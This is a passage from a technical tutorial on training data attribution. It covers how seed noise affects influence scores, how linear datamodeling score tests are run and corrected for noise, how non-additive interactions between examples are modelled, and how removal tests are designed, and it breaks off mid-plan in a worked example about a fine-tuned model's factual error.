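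to the covariance, where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are an example's average losses in the old and new stages. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the models are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% are in one stage. The peak is therefore highest for examples whose losses differ most between the stages. In the small network, leaving out an example only around its peak changed the loss more than leaving it out at other times.

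The team also found that the influence of tokens such as delimiters changed abruptly in language models at known transitions in learning. Influence reversed in the small network, but this doesn't establish how often it reverses in large models. When it does, a score for the whole run can be close to zero because early help and later harm cancel out. The change was milder in the arithmetic study, where worked examples were most prominent before the model could solve any test problems, and isolated facts were most prominent while it was learning to solve them.

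### What to save and when to use a short window

Developers have to decide what to record before training starts, because some of it is impossible to recover afterwards.

| Method | Treatment of later updates | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Ignores them | A few checkpoints and their learning rates |
| SOURCE | Averages them within segments | A few checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps in each segment |
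| AdamW-influence | Approximates the derivative of each | Each example's gradient, the batch gradient and AdamW's two averages at every step |
| MAGIC | Computes the derivative of each exactly | The starting state, the batches in order, the learning rates, the random-number states and enough checkpoints to replay the run |

For a model with 152 million parameters, the parameters and AdamW's two averages take up about 1.8 gigabytes in single precision. Saving them at all 91,553 steps of the arithmetic run would take about 167 terabytes. A sensible default is to save the complete optimiser state at regular intervals, along with the order of the batches, the learning rates, the random-number states and the software version. A developer can then replay any stretch of training and compute the missing gradients. Checkpoints with only the parameters are enough for TracIn and basic versions of SOURCE,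 but not for an exact replay of AdamW.

A short window suits questions about a limited stretch of training, such as which data helped while a skill was emerging or which examples to use next. It is the wrong choice for measuring how much an example contributed to the finished model, because the starting checkpoint already contains everything the model learned before the window, and data used only before the window gets no score. SOURCE can cover the whole run from a few checkpoints, but it can still be slow. In the arithmetic study, it exceeded a 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment. For questions about a whole category of data, deleting the category and retraining may be more practical.

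No fixed number of steps is safe for every model. MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data well over a complete ResNet-9 run of about 600 steps, but failed over 400 steps in one of the arithmetic windows. A developer can start with 100 steps, remove random 1% subsets, retrain from the same checkpoint, and lengthen the window only while the predictions match the retraining results. For a small model, this check takes a lot of computation relative to the original training run. The 48 retraining runs for one arithmetic window processed about 2.5 million blocks of text, roughly two fifths as many as the original run. That share would be much smaller for a model trained on far more data.

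## Separating the effect of the data from the luck of one training run

MAGIC can predict almost exactly how removing an example would change a particular training run, but in the arithmetic study its rankings from different seeds hardly agreed. A score from a single model combines the example's usual effect with effects specific to that run. To separate the two, we need to know how much models trained on the same data vary.

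### Why the seed often matters more than the example

Deleting one example barely changes a large dataset, while a new seed can change all the initial weights and the order of the data. Suppose a model's loss on a query has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ across seeds, and removing a certain example raises the average loss by $\delta=0.01$. If we train one model with the example and one without it, using different seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and has the wrong sign 47% of the time.

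Averaging over $m$ such pairs reduces the standard error to $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For the effect to be twice its standard error, we need

$$m=8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

which is 800 pairs here. An effect ten times smaller would need 80,000.

Scores computed without retraining also vary, because they depend on gradients at parameters that differ from run to run. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two data orders that were identical except that two images from the same class swapped places. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

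### How often an effect stands out from the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated both attribution scores and the true effects of deletion as random quantities. They used datasets small enough to study every pair of a training image and a test image, with 135,000 pairs for handwritten digits from three classes and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 came from ten training runs with different seeds, saved after each of the last five epochs. They then used a t-test to check whether the average change in a test image's loss differed from zero.

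The p-values in the table are averaged over all pairs, or over a sample of 1,000 pairs for the full set of 60,000 digits. A low value means that noise alone would rarely produce a change this large.

| Model | Training data | What the seed changed | True effect | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network | 150 digits | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
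| Two-layer convolutional network | 150 digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 60,000 digits | Initial weights | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.247 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| Vision transformer | 150 digits | Batches | 0.786 | 0.369 | 0.093 |
| Vision transformer | 500 CIFAR-10 images | Batches | 0.777 | 0.686 | 0.522 |

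In the first row, where all runs started from the same weights, almost every training image had a consistent effect on almost every test image. Consistent effects were rare in the other rows. The small convolutional networks always had some, but the vision transformer had almost none.

These p-values are only a rough measure of noise. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, and several averages are well above that. The test compares each of the 50 models with each of the other 50 as if the 2,500 differences were independent. It also doesn't pair the runs with and without an image that shared initial weights, though pairing them could cancel some of the noise.

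The last column shows that a stable score can mislead. For 150 digits with varying initial weights, the gradient cosine was consistent across seeds even though the effect of deleting an image varied. Nguyen and colleagues call such estimates overconfident. For influence functions and the plain gradient dot product, however, the spread of the scores across seeds tracked the spread of the true effects, so a user can get some idea of which effects are noisy without deleting anything.

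### Predicting a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training on a dataset as producing a distribution of possible models, one for each seed. Attribution should then predict how that distribution shifts when we remove an example. We can measure the shift as a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or a distance between the distributions with and without the example.

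An example can have an important effect without changing the mean. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.5 in every run that includes a certain example. Without the example, it is 0.2 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. The mean is 0.5 either way, so the example has no influence on average, but half of the models trained without it do much worse on the query. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of losses is nonzero here, so it does reflect the change. One version sorts two equally long lists of outputs, pairs the values by rank and takes the root mean square of the differences, which is 0.3 in this case.

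Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a regression with one input variable. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and this second point was the most influential as measured by Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining without those images confirmed the prediction.

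However, changes in spread are harder to predict in general. In tests on random subsets of the data, only differentiation through the whole training run predicted changes in variance well; influence functions did not. Measuring the spread by retraining is safer if it matters for a decision.

### Influence functions without convexity

The usual derivation of an influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the training run instead. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ as we reduce the weight of example $z$. Leaving out the noise from batches and a constant factor, each step of gradient descent updates it by

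$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\eta_t\left[\nabla L(z,\theta_t)-H_t r_t\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the new effect of giving $z$ less weight at this step. The second is the pull of the rest of the training data, which grows as the parameters move further. If training settles at a minimum, $r_t$ stops changing when the two terms cancel, so $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which is the influence function for removing $z$. For instance, in a direction where the curvature is 2 and the example's gradient is 6, $r$ settles at 3 regardless of its starting value.

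The calculation uses only the curvature around the minimum that this run reached, but the loss can have many minima, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Adding $r/n$ to the parameters of each trained model gives an approximate sample from the distribution of models trained without $z$.

The theorem still has conditions:

- The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. A rate proportional to $1/t$ qualifies.
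- The loss must be smooth and the parameters and their derivatives must stay bounded.
- The run must end at a local minimum and approach it fast enough. At a saddle point, a tiny change in the data can have an unlimited effect.
- Curvature at the minimum can be zero in some directions, but the example's gradient must have no component in those directions. Other curvatures must stay a fixed distance above zero.

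Even then, the derivative can include a component along the flat directions that depends on the run's history, and the influence function leaves this component out. In a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, this component hardly affected the predictions. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions correlated at about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the run, and agreement was better at lower learning rates.

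This result complements the work of Bae and colleagues, who replaced retraining with a different target that the damped formula matches. Here retraining remains the target, and as training continues, the formula approaches the derivative of the retraining outcome with respect to a training example's weight. That derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in the example's weight. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent in the limit of long training, while developers often use AdamW and stop early.

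### This run or the average run

A score can aim to predict what removing an example would have done to one particular model, or what it would do on average over seeds. Both are legitimate targets. Ilyas and Engstrom show how they are related. If $f$ is the model's output after training on a changed dataset and $\hat f$ the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f-f)^2\right]=\left(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

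where the expectation is over seeds. A better method can reduce the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that ignores the seed can reduce it. Fixing the seed makes the second term zero, which is why MAGIC can come close to perfect predictions for a single run.

The effect in one run is the right target for explaining a deployed model's error, or for working out how that model would differ if it had never seen a certain document. The average effect across seeds is more useful for estimating what a data source usually contributes, or for choosing the next model's training data, because the next run will have a different seed. Averaging perfect single-run scores over many seeds gives the average effect, but the effect in any one run can't be recovered from that average.

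Some decisions depend on how much an example's effect varies between training runs, as well as on its average. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is better for a developer who will train only once and wants a reliable gain, while removing the second is better for one who will train many models and keep the best.

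An attribution method may also predict the average effect across training runs better than the effect on a single run, so averaged scores may be more useful even to someone who wants to improve particular runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to find 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. They chose a separate set for each model, and then one set for all ten by averaging the scores. When they retrained with the original seeds, both approaches improved accuracy, but the shared set helped more on average. If the scores had been accurate for their own runs, the separate sets should have done at least as well.

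Fixing the seed also does not fully define "the same run without this example". If deleting an example moves every later example up one place, all the following batches change and the two runs can diverge. A single-run test therefore has to specify how it fills the deleted example's place.

### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 runs

Earlier tests often found almost no correlation between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise was the main reason. They removed four examples from the concrete dataset, one at a time, and retrained with 500 seeds. For individual models, the predicted and measured effects were almost uncorrelated, but the correlation between their averages approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. Four examples are weak evidence of how well the method ranks a whole dataset.

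Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a larger test. LoRIF is an influence-function method that saves storage by compressing each training example's gradient, and they compared it with LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger projected gradients. The test had five steps:

1. They took 1,024 text sequences from Wikipedia as training data and 487 others as queries, and picked 50 training sequences at random before computing any scores.
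2. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the data and once without each of the 50 sequences. This took $50\times51=2{,}550$ runs.
3. Within each seed, all runs shared their initial weights, data order and batches. They deleted each sequence from its own batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, so later batches stayed the same.
4. They averaged the change in each query's loss over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the attribution scores over the 50 models trained on all the data.
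5. For each query, they computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects of the 50 deletions, then averaged over queries.

The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The scores therefore contain information about the effects of single deletions but leave much of the ranking unexplained. Noise that remains after averaging may cause some of the shortfall, and a test can estimate this noise and correct for it.

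Sharing the random choices within each seed makes the test much more sensitive. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$. With $\rho=0.9$, the earlier example needs 80 pairs instead of 800. Pairing doesn't bias the average effect, because each run on its own is still an ordinary training run. Choosing the deletions at random also matters, since testing only the top-scoring examples would give little evidence about the rest of the ranking.

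The intervals reflect only the choice of queries, and a different set of 50 deletions or seeds could change both correlations. The test used scores averaged over 50 models, so a score from one model may do worse. The effects were also easier to detect than they would be in the full collection, which has about 227 times as many sequences.

### Scoring several models

A developer who wants to predict the average effect can use the following procedure:

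1. Train several models on the same data with different seeds. Five or ten are enough to reveal serious instability. The seeds should change the initial weights as well as the data order, because Nguyen and colleagues found that initial weights caused more of the variation. If all models start from the same pretrained weights, only the random parts of fine-tuning need to vary.
2. Compute scores for each model separately and compare the rankings. Spearman correlation describes the whole list, while the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, describes the top. Two top-100 lists with 50 items in common have a Jaccard index of $50/150=0.33$. Report both.
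3. Average the scores over the models, and report each important example's standard deviation alongside its mean. An example with a high average that depends on one model is a poor candidate for deletion. Some methods average at an earlier stage. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains, TRAK averages the components of its formula before combining them, for numerical stability.
4. Check whether the average has become stable. If scores from two models have a correlation of $r$ and the variation between runs is independent, averages over two separate sets of $M$ models should have a correlation of

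$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

With $r=0.2$, averaging over ten models raises the correlation to about 0.71. This correlation measures only whether the scores are repeatable, since averaging cannot remove an error that every model shares.

If the ranking of single examples is still unstable, the developer should score groups instead, such as all documents from one source. If 100 examples each have a similar effect in the same direction, removing them together has about 100 times the effect of removing one, and detecting it takes about one ten-thousandth as many runs. The gain disappears if helpful and harmful examples in the group cancel out. Noise can still be a problem for groups, and Ilyas and colleagues trained up to 20 models for each group they removed.

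Grouping may improve stability only slightly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traced the behaviour of models for tabular data to the synthetic tasks used in pretraining, and compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised stability from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence scores, from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. The single-task rankings were already fairly stable, so grouping could not raise their stability much. Developers should choose the groups before looking at the scores, because a group of the highest-scoring examples will include some that ranked high by chance.

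## Testing scores against retrained models

Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so we check their accuracy by changing the training data, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions from the scores. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. It usually leaves out half of the training data at a time, so the effects are much larger than those of deleting a single example.

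### The procedure

The test treats the sum of the scores of all examples in a training set as a prediction of the model's output. Park and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each containing half of the examples.
2. Train five models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on each query.
3. For each query and subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
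4. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation across the 100 subsets between these sums and the averaged outputs.
5. Average the correlations over the queries, of which they used 2,000.

If $\tau_i(q)$ is the score of example $i$ for query $q$, and $\bar f_q(S_j)$ is the average output of the models trained on subset $S_j$, the result for one query is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q),\;\bar f_q(S_j)\Big)$$

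where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation over all $j$. Scores must be positive for examples whose presence raises the output. With the opposite convention, the LDS has the same size and a minus sign.

Researchers can reuse the 500 models for every query and attribution method, because testing a new query only requires running the models on it. But an unlucky draw of subsets can then shift the results for all queries together, so Park and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the subsets. Resampling only the queries would make the results look too certain.

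Wang, Deng and colleagues tripled the LDS of one influence-function method by changing its damping, so damping is worth tuning. But if a developer tries ten values and reports the highest LDS, that score will partly reflect luck. It is safer to choose the damping on some of the subsets and compute the reported LDS on the rest.

### What 0, 0.3 and 0.9 mean

Park and colleagues reported these values:

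| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.199 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet images | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.145 |

The influence functions did badly partly because they used only the network's last layer. More recent versions do better. EK-FAC scores averaged over ten GPT-2 models reached 0.464 on Wikipedia text, and the ASTRA solver reached 0.6 on CIFAR-10.

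An LDS is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that the predictions put two random subsets in the right order. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, an LDS of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 0.3 to about 60%, and 0.9 to about 86%. Under the same assumption, the predictions explain about 10% of the variance in the outputs at an LDS of 0.3 and 82% at 0.9. Most published values for deep networks are clearly better than chance but leave most of the variance unexplained.

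Useful scores can still have an LDS near 0 if the retrained models are too noisy or the effects depend on combinations of examples. For a single query and 100 subsets, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a value of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. An LDS of 0.9 shows that the scores rank random subsets well, but not that the scores' magnitudes are right, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged.

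### How retraining noise lowers the score

Even perfect scores can have an LDS well below 1, because the retrained models' outputs also depend on their random seeds. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) identify three sources of bias in the LDS: too few seeds per subset, too few models used to compute the attribution scores, and too few subsets.

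The effect of having few seeds follows from a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the average output from one subset to another, which is the signal that attribution should predict. Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between seeds on the same subset, and $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ the noise-to-signal ratio (not the damping, for which earlier formulas used the same letter). Averaging over $R$ seeds reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs, but it increases the variance of the outputs, so the measured correlation is

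$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation we would get with unlimited seeds.

For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.43. With five seeds, the denominator is $\sqrt{1+3.43/5}=1.298$, so a true correlation of 0.50 reads as 0.385. The same calculation for their other datasets gives:

| Dataset and model | Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.50 reads as, one seed | 0.50 reads as, five seeds | Perfect scores, five seeds |
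|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.770 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.982 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.963 |

The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the Spearman correlation is almost the same here, at 0.383 instead of 0.385. The ratios are medians over queries, so individual queries can differ a lot from them.

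Uncorrected scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable. A method that scores 0.385 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on QNLI has corrected scores of 0.50 and 0.46, so it works better on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS was 0.145 higher on QNLI than on CIFAR-10. Applying the ratios from Vary and colleagues, who used similar training setups, shrinks that gap to about 0.07, so noise in the retrained models probably caused about half of it.

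Comparing methods on the same retrained models is much safer, because the noise lowers all their scores by about the same factor. A developer can also test the parts of one method this way. When Park and colleagues left the inverse matrix out of TRAK, its LDS on photographs of cats and dogs fell from 0.499 to 0.056, while adding the leverage correction made no difference.

A method's score also depends on the test's design. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with small deletions and a fixed seed, which makes the noise-to-signal ratio zero. Its LDS of 0.96 is therefore not comparable with a score from models retrained on random halves of the data with varying seeds.

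### Correcting for the noise

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. The algorithm of Vary and colleagues works as follows for each query:

1. Train $R\geq2$ models on each of $M$ subsets. Record the mean output for each subset and the variance between its seeds.
2. Average these variances over the subsets to get the noise variance $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Compute the variance of the $M$ mean outputs and subtract $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remainder estimates the signal variance $\hat\sigma_F^2$.
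4. Divide the covariance between predictions and mean outputs by $\hat\sigma_F$ and by the standard deviation of the predictions. If the result lies outside the range from −1 to 1, replace it with the nearest limit. If either estimated variance is zero or negative, return 0.
5. Convert the result $r$ to the Spearman scale with $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$.

For example, suppose the mean outputs have a variance of 0.10, and the outputs from the two seeds on a subset have an average variance of 0.12. Averaging the two seeds halves the noise variance to 0.06, which leaves a signal variance of 0.04. An uncorrected correlation of 0.30 then becomes $0.30\times\sqrt{0.10/0.04}=0.47$.

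The correction lets a developer use a fixed number of training runs for more subsets instead of more seeds. Without it, too few seeds bias the score and too few subsets make it imprecise. By Vary and colleagues' error bounds, reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many runs without the correction and 100 times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds was less biased than the uncorrected score from twenty.

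The reported two- to fivefold reduction in training runs is for the narrower task of reproducing the standard five-seed LDS from only two seeds. The method estimates the noise-free correlation, then divides it by $\sqrt{1+\hat\lambda/5}$ to restore the usual bias. Across the three datasets and several attribution methods, it needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs to reach the same accuracy. The resulting score is useful for comparing a new result with published ones, but the noise-free value is better for any other purpose.

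The conversion in step 5 assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Vary and colleagues checked 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs and found average discrepancies below 0.006, even though GPT-2's outputs were clearly not normal. The correction also assumes that the randomness in the attribution scores is independent of the retraining, so a developer who computes scores from some of the retrained models should not use those models in the test.

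### Too few models and too few subsets

Scores from one trained model are noisy as well, and averaging them over more models raises the LDS. If $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the summed scores, the LDS for $E$ models follows from the LDS for a smaller number $K$:

$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

With $c=2$ and an LDS of 0.30 from two models, ten models should reach 0.39. We can estimate $c$ by comparing how the summed scores from different models vary across the subsets. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured values, except for single-model TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, which required five models. A forecast helps a developer decide whether to train more models. It is not evidence that the scores already computed are good, so a developer who will use a single model's scores should report the LDS for that one model.

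Spearman correlation also has a small bias when there are few subsets. On average, the measured value differs from the true one by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation. For a true value of 0.50, Kendall's correlation is typically about 0.35, so the LDS is 0.005 too low with 100 subsets and 0.04 too low with ten. Averaging over more queries doesn't help, because the bias is similar for all of them. The corrected estimate is

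$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

For TRAK on CIFAR-10, this correction made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. Vary and colleagues averaged the outputs over 40 seeds per subset, so even four subsets took 160 training runs. They also averaged over 2,000 queries, and results for a single query would be far less precise.

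They have published the outputs of all the models they trained, 12,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the other two datasets. Anyone developing a new attribution method can test it on these tasks without retraining any models. A developer who wants to know whether scores are accurate for their own model still has to retrain it.

### Datamodels and whole groups

We can also compute attribution scores from the retrained models by fitting a datamodel to them. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an oracle for the LDS, because the regression finds the scores whose sums best match the retrained models' outputs. With enough training runs, the datamodel's LDS on new subsets would be the highest that any additive scores could achieve.

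Fitting a datamodel for individual examples can take hundreds of thousands of training runs. The datamodels in the first table used 5,000 models for CIFAR-10 and still scored lower than TRAK with 20 models, so a datamodel fitted to a few hundred runs is not a useful upper limit for other methods' scores.

Testing groups of examples requires far fewer runs. Suppose we divide the data into ten sources and include each source in half of 200 training runs. The average output with a source minus the average without it estimates its effect with a standard error of about $0.14\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outputs. Each source has to be included or left out whole, because random halves of the individual examples would each contain about half of every source.

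### When contributions do not add up

Summing scores assumes that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of their leave-one-out effects. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library that can compute the LDS, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails for duplicates, such as the two 10s in the toy data, and for facts that are useful only in combination.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model answers a question correctly if its training data includes group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Each group's score is its Shapley value, the average change in correctness from adding the group, over all the orders in which the groups could be added. By symmetry, each score is 1/4, so the predicted sum for any subset of two groups is 1/2. But models trained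 on four of the six such subsets answer correctly, while those trained on {1, 2} or {3, 4} fail. The LDS on these subsets is undefined because the predictions never vary, even though the scores contain no error.

One solution is to model the interactions directly. Let $z_j$ be 1 if group $j$ is in the training data and 0 otherwise. A tensor-network datamodel can predict the output as a sum of $R$ products:

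$$\hat v=f_{11}(z_1)\cdots f_{1d}(z_d)+\dots+f_{R1}(z_1)\cdots f_{Rd}(z_d)$$

Each factor has one value if its group is in the training data and another if it is not. A product can involve all $d$ groups, so the model can represent interactions of any order with $2dR$ numbers. The four-group example needs four products. 24 groups have almost 17 million possible subsets, but a model with four products has only 192 numbers to fit. Heidari and colleagues also tested a second version, which links the groups in a chain.

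The experiment used small transformers, each trained on a subset of 24 groups of examples. Each group taught one of the three steps required to solve an addition problem, with several groups per step. The table shows the squared error of predictions for new subsets, where 1 means no better than always predicting the average. The last column shows the error when every group teaching one required step is removed.

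| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear model, so its error came mostly from assuming additivity, not from too little data. In a smaller version with eight groups, the kernel regression's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes. When Heidari and colleagues reduced the same model to one Shapley value per group and summed those values, the correlation fell to 0.386.

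They designed this task to have strong interactions, so it shows that an LDS can miss a lot but not how often this happens. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different combinations of documents about sports and music. The share of variance explained rose from 0.579 with a linear datamodel to 0.668 with a tensor network. On news classification, the tensor-network chain was slightly ahead at one number of subsets, but simpler nonlinear models did better across all the numbers they tried.

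Interactions can also change as a model learns. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic problems. For the longest problems, the best linear predictor left up to 66% of the variance unexplained during training but only about 22% at the end. Two halves of the same kind of data reinforced each other while the models were learning to solve those problems, but by the end of training either half largely made up for the other's absence.

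Choosing a different output can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues used the log-odds of the correct label instead of the loss because the log-odds is closer to a sum of contributions from the training examples. If an LDS is low, the developer can test another output on the same retrained models with little extra work, but that output must still measure the behaviour they care about.

### The examples at the top of the list

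A developer usually looks at the highest-scoring examples, but the LDS depends on the scores of all examples. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, and for one query 100 of them each change the output by 0.01 and the rest by 0.001, with positive and negative effects equally common. When models are retrained on random halves of the data, each example contributes variance equal to a quarter of its squared effect, so the 100 most important examples contribute only 17% of the total. A method that scored those 100 as zero and everything else perfectly would have an LDS of about 0.9. A method that scored those 100 perfectly and everything else as zero would only reach about 0.4, although it would be much more useful for finding the causes of an error.

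Random halves also almost never test the case a developer is interested in, a model trained without any of the 100, because a typical half contains about 50 of them.

The average over queries can also hide failures. An average LDS of 0.3 may mean that every query scores about 0.3, or that the attribution scores are fairly good for half the queries (0.6) and useless for the rest (0). Some queries may have no signal because the output hardly depends on which half of the data the model saw. The noise correction helps to find these queries, since their estimated signal variance is close to zero or negative. The spread of the LDS across queries and the number of queries without a measurable signal are worth reporting.

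### Deleting single examples

Leave-one-out correlation compares scores with the effects of deleting single examples. It doesn't assume that the effects of separate deletions add up, but it takes a very large number of retraining runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* found that the ranking of methods by LDS was mostly the same across subset sizes, but every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed.

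A leave-one-out effect of zero can also be misleading. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) fitted a curve through a few points, three of which were close together. Deleting the middle one left the curve unchanged, because its neighbours held the curve in place. They regard this as a failure of leave-one-out, since the three points together clearly determine the prediction nearby. The zero correctly measures the effect of deleting only that point, but it doesn't mean the point contributed nothing. Retraining on random halves of the training set partly avoids this problem, because both neighbours are missing from about a quarter of the halves.

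### Removing the top-ranked examples

The most direct way to test the top of a ranking is to remove those training examples and retrain. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* did this for 100 test items that the original models had classified correctly with all five seeds. For each item, it removed the $k$ training examples with the highest scores and retrained with three seeds, then counted how many items the new models got wrong. One value of $k$ takes 300 training runs per attribution method, so trying six values takes 1,800. The retrained models can't be shared between methods, as the models for an LDS can, because each method removes different examples.

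A related measure is brittleness, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes as the number of top-ranked training examples that must be removed to flip a prediction. A smaller number means the method found more important examples. The number is only an upper limit on the deletions needed, since a better method might flip the prediction with fewer.

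The two kinds of test can favour different methods. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when scores were averaged over ten models, but removing its top-ranked images caused more errors than removing those of any other method. Tong and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect such differences for TRAK, because its errors disrupt the exact order of examples more than they hide the most influential ones. They also warn that TRAK may miss even the most influential examples if the gradients are projected to too few dimensions.

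Removing the top $k$ examples still assumes additivity. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the $k$ highest-scoring examples form the most influential set of that size if contributions add up. In the four-group example, all scores are equal, but removing groups 1 and 2 makes the model fail, while removing groups 1 and 3 does not. If removal has no effect, the method may have picked the wrong examples, or the remaining examples may have compensated for their removal.

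The test also requires a matched random control that removes the same number of comparable examples, chosen at random. Removing any 500 photographs of cats will probably make a model worse at recognising cats, so the control should remove 500 other photographs of cats. A second comparison, which removes examples chosen by representation similarity or BM25, shows whether the attribution method improves on a simple search.

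### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Method A is generally more accurate than method B | LDS on the same retrained models | Says little about the top of the ranking |
| The scores are equally accurate on two datasets | LDS corrected for noise on both | Interactions may differ between the datasets |
| These examples caused this behaviour | Remove them and retrain, with a matched random control | Other examples may compensate |
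| This single example changed the model | Leave-one-out retraining with many seeds | Very small effects |
| These data sources depend on each other | Retrain on combinations of whole sources | Practical only for a limited number of sources |

Consider again the developer whose fine-tuned model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The training data has 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, and suppose each fine-tuning run takes one hour on one graphics processor. The developer wants to delete the 200 highest-scoring pairs, and would also like to know whether the scores can be trusted for other factual errors. A reasonable plan has three stages:

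1. **Removal test, 40 runs.** Fine-tune with ten seeds on each of four datasets: the full data, the data without the 200 highest-scoring pairs, the data without the 200 pairs that BM25 ranks highest, and the data without 200 random pairs of similar topic and length. Draw new random pairs for each seed. If the difference in log-probability between "Sydney" and "Canberra" has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, the difference between two datasets has a standard error of about 0.13. The test can then detect effects of roughly 0.27 or more.
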